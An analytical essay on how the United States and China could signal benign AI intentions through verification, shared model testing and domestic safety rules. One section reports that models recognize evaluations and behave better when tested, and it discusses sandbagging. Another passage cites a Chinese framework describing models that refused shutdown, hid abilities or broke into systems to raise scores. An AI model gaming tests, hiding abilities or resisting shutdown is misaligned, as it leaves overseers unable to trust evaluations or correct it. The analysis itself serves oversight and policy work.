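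| Dates | How fast the program is moving | More, if the notice comes before the run starts |
| Purpose | Little | Little, because the statement is cheap talk |
| Safety tests | Which dangers the developer can measure | That it takes accidents seriously, as an expansionist state might too |
| Test results | What the model can do, including any skill at hacking | Little, because the government chooses what to publish |

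Computing power is the easiest of these to check. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by the UN's scientific advisers, calls it one of the most promising areas for verification, partly because developers cannot build frontier models without it. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* argues that leading companies in both the United States and China probably already understand general technical measures of this kind, so publishing them would barely change the balance between the two countries. If so, a state of either type could publish them without giving up much, and doing so would be weak evidence of its aims.

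Advance notice of a training run reveals more about a state's intentions. If a run takes three months and the government announces it a month ahead, its rival gets four months' warning before the model exists. A state that hoped to surprise its rival with a breakthrough would lose much of that surprise. A security-seeking state would lose less, although it would still be telling a possible enemy where and when to look.

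*Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) examines an agreement of this kind between the United States and China. Each country would declare every training run above a certain size before it began. Laboratories and cloud companies would keep records that are hard to alter, and a joint body would compare them with counts of chips and ask for access if something looked wrong. Daley, a computer scientist, thinks both governments might accept this if they expected development to continue and neither thought a short lead would last. A leader that expected its advantage to become permanent would have little reason to warn its rival. As with an offer to pause, agreeing would therefore reveal more about a leader's aims than about a follower's.

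Disclosing training runs and sharing evaluations can't reassure a rival if a government can hide a run. An expansionist state could describe nine commercial runs in great detail and conceal a tenth for its army. The rival needs to know that the list of declared runs is complete, which requires a way to find undeclared chips.

### Three grades of shared evaluation

Two governments could share evaluations by exchanging test methods, running the same tests separately and comparing results, or letting each other's experts test their models. The table ranks these options by how much an expansionist state would lose from each, starting with the least.

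| Grade | What a participant gives up | How an expansionist state could limit its loss |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanging test methods | Some knowledge of how to test | Share only harmless methods |
| Running the same tests separately | Some knowledge of what its models can do | Report false results or leave out its best model |
| Letting the rival test its models | Direct evidence of what its models can do | Submit a weaker model and hide the best one |

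#### Exchanging test methods

An expansionist state might gain from exchanging testing methods. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) points out that the techniques testers often need to draw out a model's best performance can also improve the model. Telling early language models to "think step by step", for example, made them much better at many tasks. A good test for a dangerous skill can also guide someone trying to build a model with that skill. Rivals can avoid these risks by sticking to subjects such as bias and false statements, but an expansionist state could then take part without giving up anything it cares about. The 2026 US–Chinese plan to exchange testing practices is a signal of this weakest kind.

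Exchanging methods can still make both countries safer. Bucknall and colleagues recall that in the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. The United States benefited if Soviet weapons were harder to set off by accident, whatever the Soviet Union's aims were.

#### Running the same tests separately

If each country tests its own models, neither has to share them with the other. This would suit the modest approach that *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) calls "AI safety in parallel". Each side would still have to believe the results the other reports. Both could first test the same public model to check that their methods agree, but this would not show that either side was honest about its secret models.

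If both governments found the same danger in their own AI models, they might need less trust in each other to hold back. In the threshold model, a shared fear that racing would end in disaster lowered the trust each side needed from 67 percent to 33 percent. Even an expansionist government could have reason to report such a finding truthfully, since it would suffer from the disaster too.

#### Letting the rival test

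How much a state gives up by admitting testers depends on the model. Anyone can already download and test many Chinese models, so Beijing would give up little by inviting Americans to examine them. A state would risk far more by granting access to an unreleased model, or to one without its safeguards. Testers could discover abilities that the owner meant to keep secret, and Bucknall and colleagues warn that a hostile tester might tamper with the model or the systems around it.

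An expansionist state with a powerful secret model would have the most to lose from direct testing, but only if it had to submit that model. Otherwise it could submit last year's model. Direct testing therefore belongs at the top of the ranking only when the rival can confirm that it is testing the state's strongest model.

Bucknall and colleagues asked which kinds of cooperation between rivals are safest, and concluded that joint testing is harder than agreeing on safety procedures or doing research on verification. A government looking for evidence of its rival's intentions would learn less from the safest kinds, because an expansionist state would accept those most readily.

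### Why openness can be dangerous

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain why governments seldom allow each other enough access. They begin by asking why agreements to limit weapons are rare, when two states could usually save money by making one and each could prove its compliance by allowing inspections. With good enough inspections, neither would need to know the other's intentions, because it would catch any cheating in time to respond.

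They answer that inspectors learn more than whether a state is cheating. Inspectors may also discover how to attack a base, how few weapons it holds or how well the weapons work. An agreement therefore needs inspections that are thorough enough to deter cheating but don't reveal so much that the inspecting state would rather break the agreement and exploit what it has learned.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the requirements can conflict. Suppose a state would gain 6 by cheating unnoticed and lose 4 if its rival caught it. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of detection reaches 60 percent. The rival's spies and satellites alone provide a 20 percent chance. Inspections can raise that chance, but every 10 percentage points they add also gives the rival military information worth 1. The rival values the agreement at 3, so it would gain by breaking the agreement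 if inspections added more than 30 points. The inspected state can therefore safely allow only a 50 percent chance of detection, so no agreement is possible. If each 10 points revealed half as much, the state could safely allow 80 percent, and any chance between 60 and 80 percent would work.

In the full model, two states can always reach an agreement if inspections reveal whether each state is complying and nothing else. This holds however tempting cheating is, even if it would give a state a decisive weapon. If one state cheated, its rival would see it at once and could respond as it would have without an agreement, so the rival would be no worse off.

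#### Three historical tests

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on the interwar powers, the Cold War and Iraq. They estimate that the arms races in these cases account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited their battleships but not their armies or air forces. Spies could see a battleship under construction, so the battleship limits didn't require inspections. Limits on aircraft would have, because factories could quickly switch from civilian planes to bombers. Britain refused inspections partly because its stocks of war material were dangerously low. If France had discovered this, it might have stopped relying on Britain's promise to defend it.

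Iraq resisted inspectors in the 1990s although it had ended its weapons programs by 1996. The inspectors wanted to enter Saddam Hussein's palaces and question staff of the office that had hidden the weapons. That office also protected Saddam, and the United States was trying to overthrow him. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials mostly took Iraq's obstruction as a sign that it had weapons to hide, a mistake that helped cause the 2003 war.

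A state's refusal to open its AI laboratories would be similarly ambiguous. An expansionist state might refuse because it was cheating, while a security-seeking state might refuse because it feared theft or sabotage. A rival that treated every refusal as proof of bad intentions would repeat the American error.

#### The problem in AI data centers

Coe and Vaynman argue that the conflict is worst when inspectors must look closely and when other secrets are nearby. Both are true of AI data centers, because satellites cannot see what the chips are computing, and the same chips may run both commercial and secret work. Daley adds that records of chip use could reveal how fast a country can mobilize its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do military work. A list of training sites would also help a rival planning sabotage. Inspectors with access to the computers might be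 able to steal a model, a risk that does not arise with battleships.

Better monitoring technology does not necessarily reassure rivals. An AI system good at spotting forbidden training runs would also be good at working out a laboratory's schedule from power records and lists of failed chips. A government that feared this might release less data, and its rival would then be less certain and demand more access.

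The question of how much certainty is enough is also political. In early 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered the United States three inspections a year to police a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the Americans asked for seven. Daley notes that neither number came from a seismologist. The treaty the two countries signed that year did not cover underground tests, the ones that needed inspections.

### Proving compliance without giving away secrets

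The United States and the Soviet Union overcame part of this problem in the INF Treaty. American negotiators first proposed inspections of any missile site at any time, then realized that they could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms themselves. They later devised a sensor for the gate of a missile factory that could detect whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the technical details of the permitted ones. Researchers are looking for similar methods for AI.

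#### A secure testing site

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) contains the most ambitious proposal. Two rivals would jointly build and guard a neutral data center.

1. As a developer trains a model at home, its computers produce a *cryptographic commitment*, a short string of characters that matches only the exact data and code used.
2. The developer later sends the data, code and model to the neutral site in encrypted form.
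3. The site confirms that they match the string, so the developer cannot substitute a harmless model.
4. The site runs the rival's tests and releases only the results.

The rival would learn whether the model passed without receiving a copy. The rival could keep its tests secret so the developer could not train the model to pass them. But the developer would then want proof that the tests were not designed to extract its secrets, and Harack and colleagues list methods for proving this as future work. Testing at the neutral site would also provide no information about a model trained on hidden chips.

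#### Neutral testers

A third country or an international body could do the testing and report only whether a state had complied. Coe and Vaynman say this would, in principle, remove the conflict between openness and security. But each side would have to trust the tester to report the other's violations and to keep spies out. Iraq had reason to doubt that its inspectors would do either. Spies would have even more reason to target an AI tester if it held the best models of two rival powers.

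#### Hardware attestation

In *hardware attestation*, a chip or an attached device produces a signed record of what it has run. Some leading chips already include *confidential computing*, which lets outsiders confirm what program is running without seeing the data. But each country would have to trust the chip's maker. Harack and colleagues say nobody can check the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it, so neither China nor the United States could rule out a hidden function in a chip made by the other. Simpler devices attached to the cables between chips could avoid this problem, because the two countries could build or inspect them together.

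#### How ready these tools are

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) drew on 18 expert interviews to examine tools for overseeing thousands of AI chips over several months. They propose six largely independent layers of verification, so that a cheater who got past one might still be caught by another. The table compares their judgments with those of Harack and colleagues.

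| Tool | Readiness in 2025 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Some exist, but new ones would take several years to spread | Each side must trust the chip's maker |
| Devices that monitor traffic between chips | Perhaps several months of focused work for a first version | Nobody has proved them at scale |
| Sensors that measure power use and similar signs | Need research | A cheater may disguise the work |
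| Whistleblower programs | Could start soon | Insiders may stay loyal |
| Interviews with staff | Could start soon | Staff may lie |
| National intelligence | In use | The other side cannot easily check the findings |

Baker and colleagues expected that a determined state could get around the chip-based and device-based layers until researchers had made substantial progress. Harack and colleagues judged that states could not verify rules on data center computations in 2025 but could do so after five years of serious effort. They expected verification of AI in weapons to remain limited even after that effort.

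Physical inspection could fill some of the gaps sooner. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that visits to data centers can often replace technical tools that do not yet exist. But visits expose the most secrets, and the tools are meant to prevent that exposure.

Newer work does not report that the main obstacles have been overcome. In August 2026 Daley wrote that researchers had measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but that it was still conjecture whether a full system could keep its secrets from a hostile state. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* reports that on July 28 leading figures from the major AI developers had asked the US government to support tools for pacing AI development, which suggests that the tools were not ready.

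Even perfect tools could not verify a state's motives, only its conduct. Harack and colleagues leave out agreements about intentions because inspectors cannot observe intentions. Verification can still affect how much a state's cooperation reveals about its motives. Inspections expose some secrets of both types of state. They also take away the chance to cheat, which matters only to a state that might want to cheat. A good filter on what inspectors see protects more of those secrets, which makes it harder for a security-seeking state to justify refusing inspections.

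### What governments and experts have tried

Several governments have practiced joint testing, but with other friendly governments. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, founded in 2024, does not include China. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

| Results published | What the network tested | Who took part |
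|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | General knowledge, invented answers and use of several languages | Led by the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore |
| February 2025 | Whether models follow safety rules in different languages | Nine members, led by Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom |
| July 2025 | Whether AI agents leak data, assist fraud or carry out cyberattacks | Nine members |

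The first exercise, a pilot on a single public model, Meta's Llama 3.1, showed that small differences in how institutes ran a test could change the score. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) describes the second, in which the members tested two open models with more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages, including Mandarin. The models' safeguards worked better in some languages than in others, and so did the AI systems that graded their answers.

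The third exercise tested *agents*, AI systems that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cyberattack tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The organizers were more interested in how to test agents than in how any model scored. Neither the AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise* nor the Australian account of the second exercise names the United States as a participant.

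These exercises belong mostly to the middle grade, since institutes ran common tests and compared what they found. Allies have occasionally gone further, as in 2024, when the American and British institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release. None of the participants needed to convince an enemy of its intentions, so the exercises are evidence about the technical side of sharing rather than about reassurance. That evidence gives some cause for caution, because even friendly institutes that wanted to agree had trouble getting comparable results. Rivals would also have to decide whether a discrepancy came from an honest difference in method or deception.

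The network has since concentrated on measurement. In December 2025 it dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (UK government, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*). In July 2026 it completed its first guide to good practice, which is meant for independent testers (NAAIMES, 2026). The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) presents the guide. Publishing such advice is again the lowest grade of sharing, and China can read it without joining the network.

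The US government also sees the network as a place to compete. NIST (2026), the agency that houses CAISI, said the center would use the network to "advocate for U.S. interests" as well as for sound measurement. Chen (2026) reports in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that China is building its own state-led safety benchmark. If the two countries settle on different tests, their results will be harder to compare.

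#### Unofficial work between Americans and Chinese

Scholars have cooperated more than governments. Bucknall and colleagues found that China had been the most common foreign partner of American AI safety researchers since 2017, although most American papers had no foreign authors. At a 2024 meeting in Venice, senior Western and Chinese scientists called for more work on verification.

In November 2026 a group of Chinese and Western experts published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026), a joint study of how to turn broad goals into claims that the other side can check. They consider three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. They say that the mechanisms vary in maturity and that practical arrangements will need more research, testing and contact with officials.

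Neither government gave up anything when these experts published, so their work is weak evidence of official intentions, though it could matter more as preparation. During the Cold War, an international group of scientists spent two decades developing ways to detect nuclear tests, and negotiators later used many of its ideas in the treaty banning such tests. AI is moving too fast for anyone to wait that long, and Daley suggests short rounds of testing that could begin unofficially.

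### When models recognize a test

Shared evaluations have a further weakness that missile inspections did not, because a model may detect that it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would. In June 2026 the research lab Neo Research found that two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, could tell when they were being evaluated (Constantin, 2026, *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*). DeepSeek's model wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was probably fictional. According to Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, Chinese models had gone within a few months from almost never recognizing tests to doing so nearly as often as American ones.

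An example with invented figures shows how much this could matter. Suppose half of all models are dangerous, and a test catches 90 percent of the dangerous ones and passes every safe one. A model that passes is then 91 percent likely to be safe. If dangerous models recognize the test 60 percent of the time and behave well whenever they do, the test catches only 36 percent of dangerous models, and a model that passes is 61 percent likely to be safe.

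A developer could also train a model to hide its abilities during tests, a practice called *sandbagging*. A rival that saw a low hacking score could not easily tell whether the model lacked the skill, had recognized the test and held back, or was following its owner's instructions to do badly. Evidence of a dangerous ability is easier to believe, because a model that breaks into a network during a test has shown that it can. A government can therefore more easily use shared tests to convince its rival that a danger is real than to convince it that a model is harmless.

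Secret tests at a neutral site would stop a developer from training on the exact questions, but a model might still recognize that a situation is artificial. Testers could make their scenarios more realistic by copying them from records of how companies and armies use AI, but those records are among the secrets a government would least want to share with a rival.

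## The record: domestic AI safety rules as evidence of sincere concern

Governments write AI rules mainly for their own companies, but rivals can read them. A rival might learn more from such a rule than from a diplomatic promise, because the rule imposes burdens at home and its makers usually had domestic problems in mind rather than a foreign audience. China, the United States and the European Union have all adopted AI rules since 2023, although many address harms that a foreign rival has no reason to fear.

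### How a choice at home can build trust abroad

In 1958 the Egyptian president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, cracked down on his country's communists. American officials had compared him to Hitler only months earlier, but they began repairing relations because a leader who jailed communists seemed less likely to side with Moscow.

The political scientist Roseanne McManus and her coauthors mention this episode in *The Domestic Sources of International Trust*. They argue, according to Penn State's *McManus Publishes Article in APSR*, that domestic choices are often more useful than arms reductions for building trust between rivals, because such choices can reveal a state's intentions without opening it to exploitation.

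In Kydd's game, a security-seeking state's first step is risky because its payoff depends on what the rival does. Many domestic choices are safer. A government that reforms its welfare system gets much the same result however foreigners respond. McManus and her coauthors call this property *independence* and add it to the first round of a game like Kydd's, on a scale from 0 to 1. When independence is 0, the rival's choice matters as much as in the original game, and when it is 1, the rival's choice makes no difference.

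The payoffs from the earlier examples show the effect. Suppose a security-seeking state gets 4 from restraint and 3 from racing on the part of its payoff that doesn't depend on the rival. If independence is 0.8 and the state is certain that its rival will race, restraint brings 80 percent of 4 plus 20 percent of 0, or 3.2, while racing brings 80 percent of 3 plus 20 percent of 2, or 2.8. The state therefore chooses restraint even though it expects nothing in return, as it would whenever independence is above two-thirds. An expansionist state instead gets 4 from racing and 3 from restraint on the independent part, so restraint would bring it 2.4 and racing 3.6.

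When a state's choice is independent enough, reassurance can work even if trust starts near zero, and the first step no longer has to fall within a narrow range of sizes. A security-seeking state will then take a step of any size, so it can choose one that an expansionist state would refuse. The signal still fails when trust is very high, because an expansionist state then gains too much by pretending to be security-seeking.

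A domestic choice reveals aims abroad only if the two are correlated. The model requires just a moderate correlation, and McManus and her coauthors accept that it varies with the setting. They build on *The Domestic Sources of International Reputation* (Goldfien, Joseph and McManus 2022), which linked leaders' sensitivity to the costs of certain domestic choices with their sensitivity to the costs of fighting.

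#### Evidence from the Cold War

McManus and her coauthors test the theory on two cases. The first is the Soviet Union under Gorbachev, who released the dissident physicist Andrei Sakharov from internal exile in 1986 and loosened controls on speech. Exit visas for Soviet Jews rose from 1,000 in 1986 to 80,000 in 1988. Kydd called the INF Treaty of December 1987 the first important costly signal from Moscow, but McManus and her coauthors think these reforms had already begun to build trust and made the treaty easier to conclude. Yarhi-Milo's account gives the early reforms less weight, since Reagan still thought Soviet aims were expansionist in early 1987.

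The second case is South Korea after Park Chung-hee's coup in May 1961. American intelligence analysts could not rule out that Park was a communist agent. The United States withheld its support while he suppressed communists and reorganized the economy, which he wanted to do anyway. By October the American ambassador was writing that the new regime "offers much hope", and President Kennedy received Park that autumn.

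Two cases chosen to illustrate a theory are weak evidence for it, and South Korea was a dependent ally rather than a rival. Signals of this kind were also unusually likely to work during the Cold War, because ideology linked a government's treatment of communists or dissidents to its choice of allies. A government's rules for chatbots have no similar link to its plans for a rival.

### Which AI rules could work this way

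AI rules differ in how much their cost depends on what a rival does.

| Kind of rule | Does its cost depend on the rival? | What a rival could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labels on AI-generated images | Hardly at all | Almost nothing about aims abroad |
| Tests for catastrophic risks before release | Partly, because delay costs more if the rival is close behind | That the government takes accidents seriously |
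| Limits on training runs | Heavily | More about aims, if the government dares to adopt them |

A rival learns the least about a country's intentions from the rules that are safest to adopt. Testing rules fall between the safest and the riskiest. Some of their benefits don't depend on what the rival does, since a model that escaped control or helped a terrorist might do its first damage at home.

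A foreign analyst might conclude from a testing rule that the government thinks AI is dangerous and that it would not exploit a rival's restraint. The first conclusion is much easier to support. Suppose the analyst starts out thinking there is a 50 percent chance that a government takes catastrophic risk seriously. If 60 percent of concerned governments would require such tests and only 15 percent of unconcerned ones would, the rule raises the analyst's estimate to 80 percent. A censorship rule that 90 percent of each group would adopt would leave the estimate at 50 percent. But if expansionist governments are as likely to be concerned as security-seeking ones, the analyst learns nothing about the government's aims from the testing rule.

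Evidence of concern can still help, because two governments that both fear a disaster need less trust in each other to hold back.

### China's rules

China regulates AI more strictly than the United States does, but mostly to control what its citizens see. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit content that incites subversion. They don't cover organizations that develop models without offering them to the Chinese public, so a laboratory could train a dangerous model in private without breaking the rules.

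Under a related standard, developers must filter their training data and test each model against a list of 31 risks. In a post about the paper *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, a coauthor calls these rules far more onerous than Western rules on catastrophic risk. For example, developers must keep models from saying "May 35", a code for June 4, 1989, when the army crushed the Tiananmen protests.

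The best evidence of enforcement also concerns content. Since September 2025, Chinese services have had to label AI-generated material. Mills (2026), in *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026*, reports that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, sanctioned apps, including Jianying and Jimeng AI, for breaking the labeling rules. Both apps belong to ByteDance, one of China's largest technology companies.

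Another set of binding rules protects consumers. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes a regulation on AI companions that requires parental consent for children under 14. According to the University of Cologne, providers must send reminders to users who have chatted for more than two hours, and must undergo a security assessment once they pass a million registered users. A state of either type might want these protections, and adopting them would not require it to give up any military power.

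#### Rules on catastrophic risk

China's main documents on catastrophic risk are the three editions of its AI Safety Governance Framework, none of which is a binding law. A standards committee called TC260 prepared them under CAC guidance.

The framework's first edition, from September 2024, said that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. AsiaOne's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that the second edition added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that the second edition covered catastrophic risks in more depth, including the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, quoted in China Daily, called the change a "major leap" and said the framework aimed to protect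 humanity's long-term survival.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) goes further. Its preface says that AI has begun to improve itself, and that people should watch whether the speed and direction of this will escape human control. TC260 describes models that refused to shut down, hid their abilities from testers or broke into real systems to raise their test scores. It also calls for work on agreed principles for catastrophic risk. Yet the framework calls promoting innovation the "first priority", and its statement of principles sets no level of danger at which a developer must stop.

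Binding rules have lagged behind this language. China added an AI clause to its Cybersecurity Law, but the clause created no new obligations for developers, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. China's first national AI security standards focused on current harms. A major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of AI but ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it considered the risk unlikely to materialize in the near term.

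The gap narrowed somewhat in 2026. In May, Chinese regulators issued guidelines for AI agents in which they named "operational loss of control" as a risk and called on developers to better detect and block improper behavior. A foreign ministry official said in August that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation, AsiaOne reports. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a summary of press reports from November, describes how officials were preparing safety standards and a law covering data, computing power and algorithms, but gives no timetable. A binding law on loss of control would be much better evidence of concern than three frameworks.

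#### How Americans read them

*Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) gives a skeptical American reading. Lee, who works at the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, argues that Chinese officials mostly weigh speed against control, whereas Americans weigh it against safety. Lee cites a September essay by the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, that set out six kinds of AI risk, starting with political security. Chen worried that a convincing fake video of a senior leader could set off unrest. He proposed stronger party leadership and better monitoring, but not slower development. Lee also questions whose control Xi Jinping means when he calls for "human control" of AI.

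Lee does not dismiss Chinese concern about frontier risks, but thinks the people who hold it have far less authority than the security and industrial ministries. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so a foreign reader may not know whether a rule is about escaped models or the party's hold on power.

One researcher, who cowrote *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, is more hopeful. In 2025 China's national emergency plan put AI security incidents in the same category as earthquakes and epidemics, which the researcher takes as a sign that officials think AI could soon kill many people. China can already make companies test their models for forbidden speech, so it could also make them test whether the models help with biological weapons. The researcher doesn't expect American leaders to take Chinese speeches on safety seriously while Chinese companies'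 safety practices remain so weak, but thinks a binding Chinese law at least as strong as California's might help bring those leaders back to negotiations.

President Trump seems to have reached his conclusion without much reference to Chinese rules. Lee reports that before meeting Xi in September 2026, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same.

### American rules

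President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the federal government about very large training runs and to share the results of their safety tests. The order also covered privacy, discrimination and jobs. No company had to stop or delay a model, so the burden was modest, but the reporting rule specifically targeted dangerous capabilities. CSET's *Costly signaling* (2023) announced an op-ed by its researcher Owen Daniels that discussed the order and the importance of clear signals in AI policy.

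Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. Since then the most important American rules on catastrophic risk have come from two states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to report serious safety incidents, protect whistleblowers and publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, including help with biological weapons and models that evade their developers' control. New York's RAISE Act has similar aims and gives companies 72 hours to report an incident.

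Neither law requires a company to get permission before it trains or releases a model. California can fine violators up to $1 million, according to Mills. That is very little for a leading AI company. By late 2026, neither state had an established record of penalties, because California's law was less than a year old and New York's was not due to take effect until January 2027.

These laws are clearer evidence of concern than China's frameworks, because they bind companies and focus on catastrophic risks. But Beijing wants to know the intentions of the president and the Pentagon, and neither wrote these laws. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In 2026 he called efforts to constrain AI a "sick conspiracy" that would only benefit China, and in November he still opposed worldwide rules, as *Trump rejects global AI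 regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (Euronews, 2026) reports. His government's private conduct did not fully match this position, since *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes official talks on the subject that September.

#### What a repeal reveals

Three days after revoking Biden's order, Trump signed a new one that made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". A Chinese analyst could easily see the revocation and the new order together as the act of an expansionist state.

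Trump's revocation of Biden's AI order and the slogans about dominance reveal less about US intentions than they seem to. Trump revoked dozens of Biden's orders on the same day, so he may have dropped this one more because Biden had signed it than because of any view about the dangers of AI. A security-seeking government that feared falling behind China might also have dropped the reporting rule. Slogans about dominance can be cheap talk just as promises of peace can, especially when they please voters.

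The repeal was better evidence of how long American signals last. Biden's order lasted less than 15 months, and a rival that had relaxed because of it would have had to reconsider. Future presidents of either party will find it harder to reassure anyone by executive order. Research by Helen Webley-Brown and Lauren Sukin on American credibility, including in nuclear matters, suggests the damage may be general. According to a summary by the Peace Research Center Prague, polarization among the American public undermines foreign trust in the United States whichever party is in power.

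By the same reasoning, a rule gains credibility by surviving an attempt to remove it. If SB 53 outlasted a determined federal challenge, Chinese officials would have more reason to expect American companies to keep reporting their risks under any president, though no more reason to trust the president.

#### How Beijing reads American policy

Chinese officials' public complaints focus on how the United States treats China. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reports that Beijing accused Washington of suppressing Chinese companies to build a "monopoly of the AI industry". When Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown in an essay but wanted to keep chip restrictions, the state-run Global Times dismissed the essay as a "Cold War playbook". None of the Chinese remarks in the article mentions American safety laws.

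Framework 3.0 shows how strongly export controls influence the Chinese view. TC260 lists them among the safety risks of AI and accuses "certain countries" of maliciously cutting off the global supply chain. It also complains that the companies behind closed models, which include most of the leading American ones, design their safeguards alone and by rules that outsiders can hardly check. Chen Yixin wrote that advanced American models could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure. A reader with these worries would welcome a California law that makes the same models less likely to escape control, but the law would not ease the worries, because it does nothing to stop the American government from using the models against China.

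### The European Union

The European Union's AI Act, in force since 2024, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. It also covers consumer products, hiring and the labeling of AI content. According to Mills, the transparency rules took effect in August 2026, but the EU postponed its rules on high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

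American and Chinese companies build nearly all frontier models, so the EU's rules on these models fall mainly on foreign companies. Europe therefore gives up much less by adopting such rules than the United States or China would. The delay also shows that a government can weaken a signal of concern without repealing any rules.

### Other reasons for the same law

A rule is good evidence of concern about catastrophe only if the government had little other reason to adopt it. Chinese content rules fail this test because they protect the party. Industrial policy may have shaped the frameworks too, since a document that treats export controls and opaque American models as safety problems also serves China's chip and open-model industries. But TC260 was not entirely one-sided, since it admitted that users can strip the safeguards from open models and that developers cannot then repair every copy.

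The frameworks also lack the main advantage of a domestic signal, that it was not staged for foreigners. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* notes that the CAC published the second edition in Chinese and English, and the third also has a full English text. The official announcement of the third edition, Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), presents the series as carrying out China's Global AI Governance Initiative, a diplomatic program. The rules that Beijing most clearly wrote for domestic purposes are binding but mostly concern content, while those that deal most fully with catastrophe are voluntary and partly meant for readers abroad.

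In the United States, electoral pressure is the more likely alternative explanation to sincere concern. Legislators in California or New York may vote for an AI law because their constituents are worried, whether or not they are worried themselves. This makes the law weaker evidence of what leaders believe, but it may be a stronger constraint because their successors will face the same voters.

Armies are a larger problem for the inference. The table compares the main rules on the points that matter most to a rival.

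| Rule | Does it address catastrophic risk? | Is it binding? | Does it restrain the military? |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's 2023 measures and labeling rules | Hardly | Yes | No, they cover services to the public |
| China's Framework 3.0 | Yes | No | No |
| Biden's 2023 order | Yes, through reporting | It was until January 2025 | No, the reporting duty fell on companies |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Yes | No, it excludes lawful federal activity |
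| EU AI Act | Yes, for the most capable models | Yes, with some duties postponed | No, it excludes military uses |

A government could obey every rule in the table and still build AI to dominate its rivals. An expansionist government that feared accidents would also have reason to pass strict safety laws. Lee finds little sign in the Chinese army's published doctrine that anyone there wants restraint. The Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's models two months after SB 53 took effect, which must have looked similar from Beijing.

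### What kind of rule would reveal more

A more revealing rule would make a government give up something that a security-seeking government could spare but an expansionist one would want to keep. For example, a law could forbid anyone, including the armed forces, to use a model shown to be capable of helping make biological weapons or escaping human control until an independent body had approved its safeguards. The law could also require that body to publish its refusals. A security-seeking government would lose some time and accept some embarrassment, while an expansionist one would have to tell outsiders about the military models it most wanted to hide, or break its own law with many officials watching.

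It also matters who loses from a rule. Bowen found that American officials believed Soviet troop cuts more readily when the Soviet leader had defied people who could remove him. Sanctions on ByteDance over labels posed no such danger to Xi, and they strengthened his regulators. Beijing could instead delay a leading company's profitable model because it had failed a test for catastrophic risk, or Washington could do the same against the wishes of the president's supporters in the technology industry. The rival would then find it harder to explain the decision as censorship or a bid for popularity.

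Covering the military makes domestic signals less safe, because the harm from delaying a weapon may depend on what the rival's army is doing, whereas the harm from delaying a chatbot mostly doesn't. A wary government might therefore begin by requiring its armed forces to report dangerous models to the independent body, without giving that body the power to block the models. An expansionist government could accept this more easily than a ban, but it would still have to let civilians outside the chain of command learn what its army had built.

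## The record: reading state intentions through private AI companies

Private companies build nearly all frontier AI, so a government watching a rival's AI program mostly sees what companies do. When a company postpones a model, gives one away or copies a competitor's, the observing government has to guess whether the rival government ordered the act, allowed it or was unable to stop it. Each possibility implies something different about the rival government's aims.

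### The attribution problem

Suppose Beijing sees a 50 percent chance that Washington is security-seeking, and a leading American company then pauses its training runs. The table uses invented figures for the chance of such a pause under each type of government.

| Washington's part in the pause | Chance of a pause if Washington is security-seeking | Chance of a pause if Washington is expansionist | Beijing's trust afterward |
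|---|---|---|---|
| It could not have stopped the company | 30% | 30% | 50% |
| It could have, but allowed the pause | 30% | 20% | 60% |
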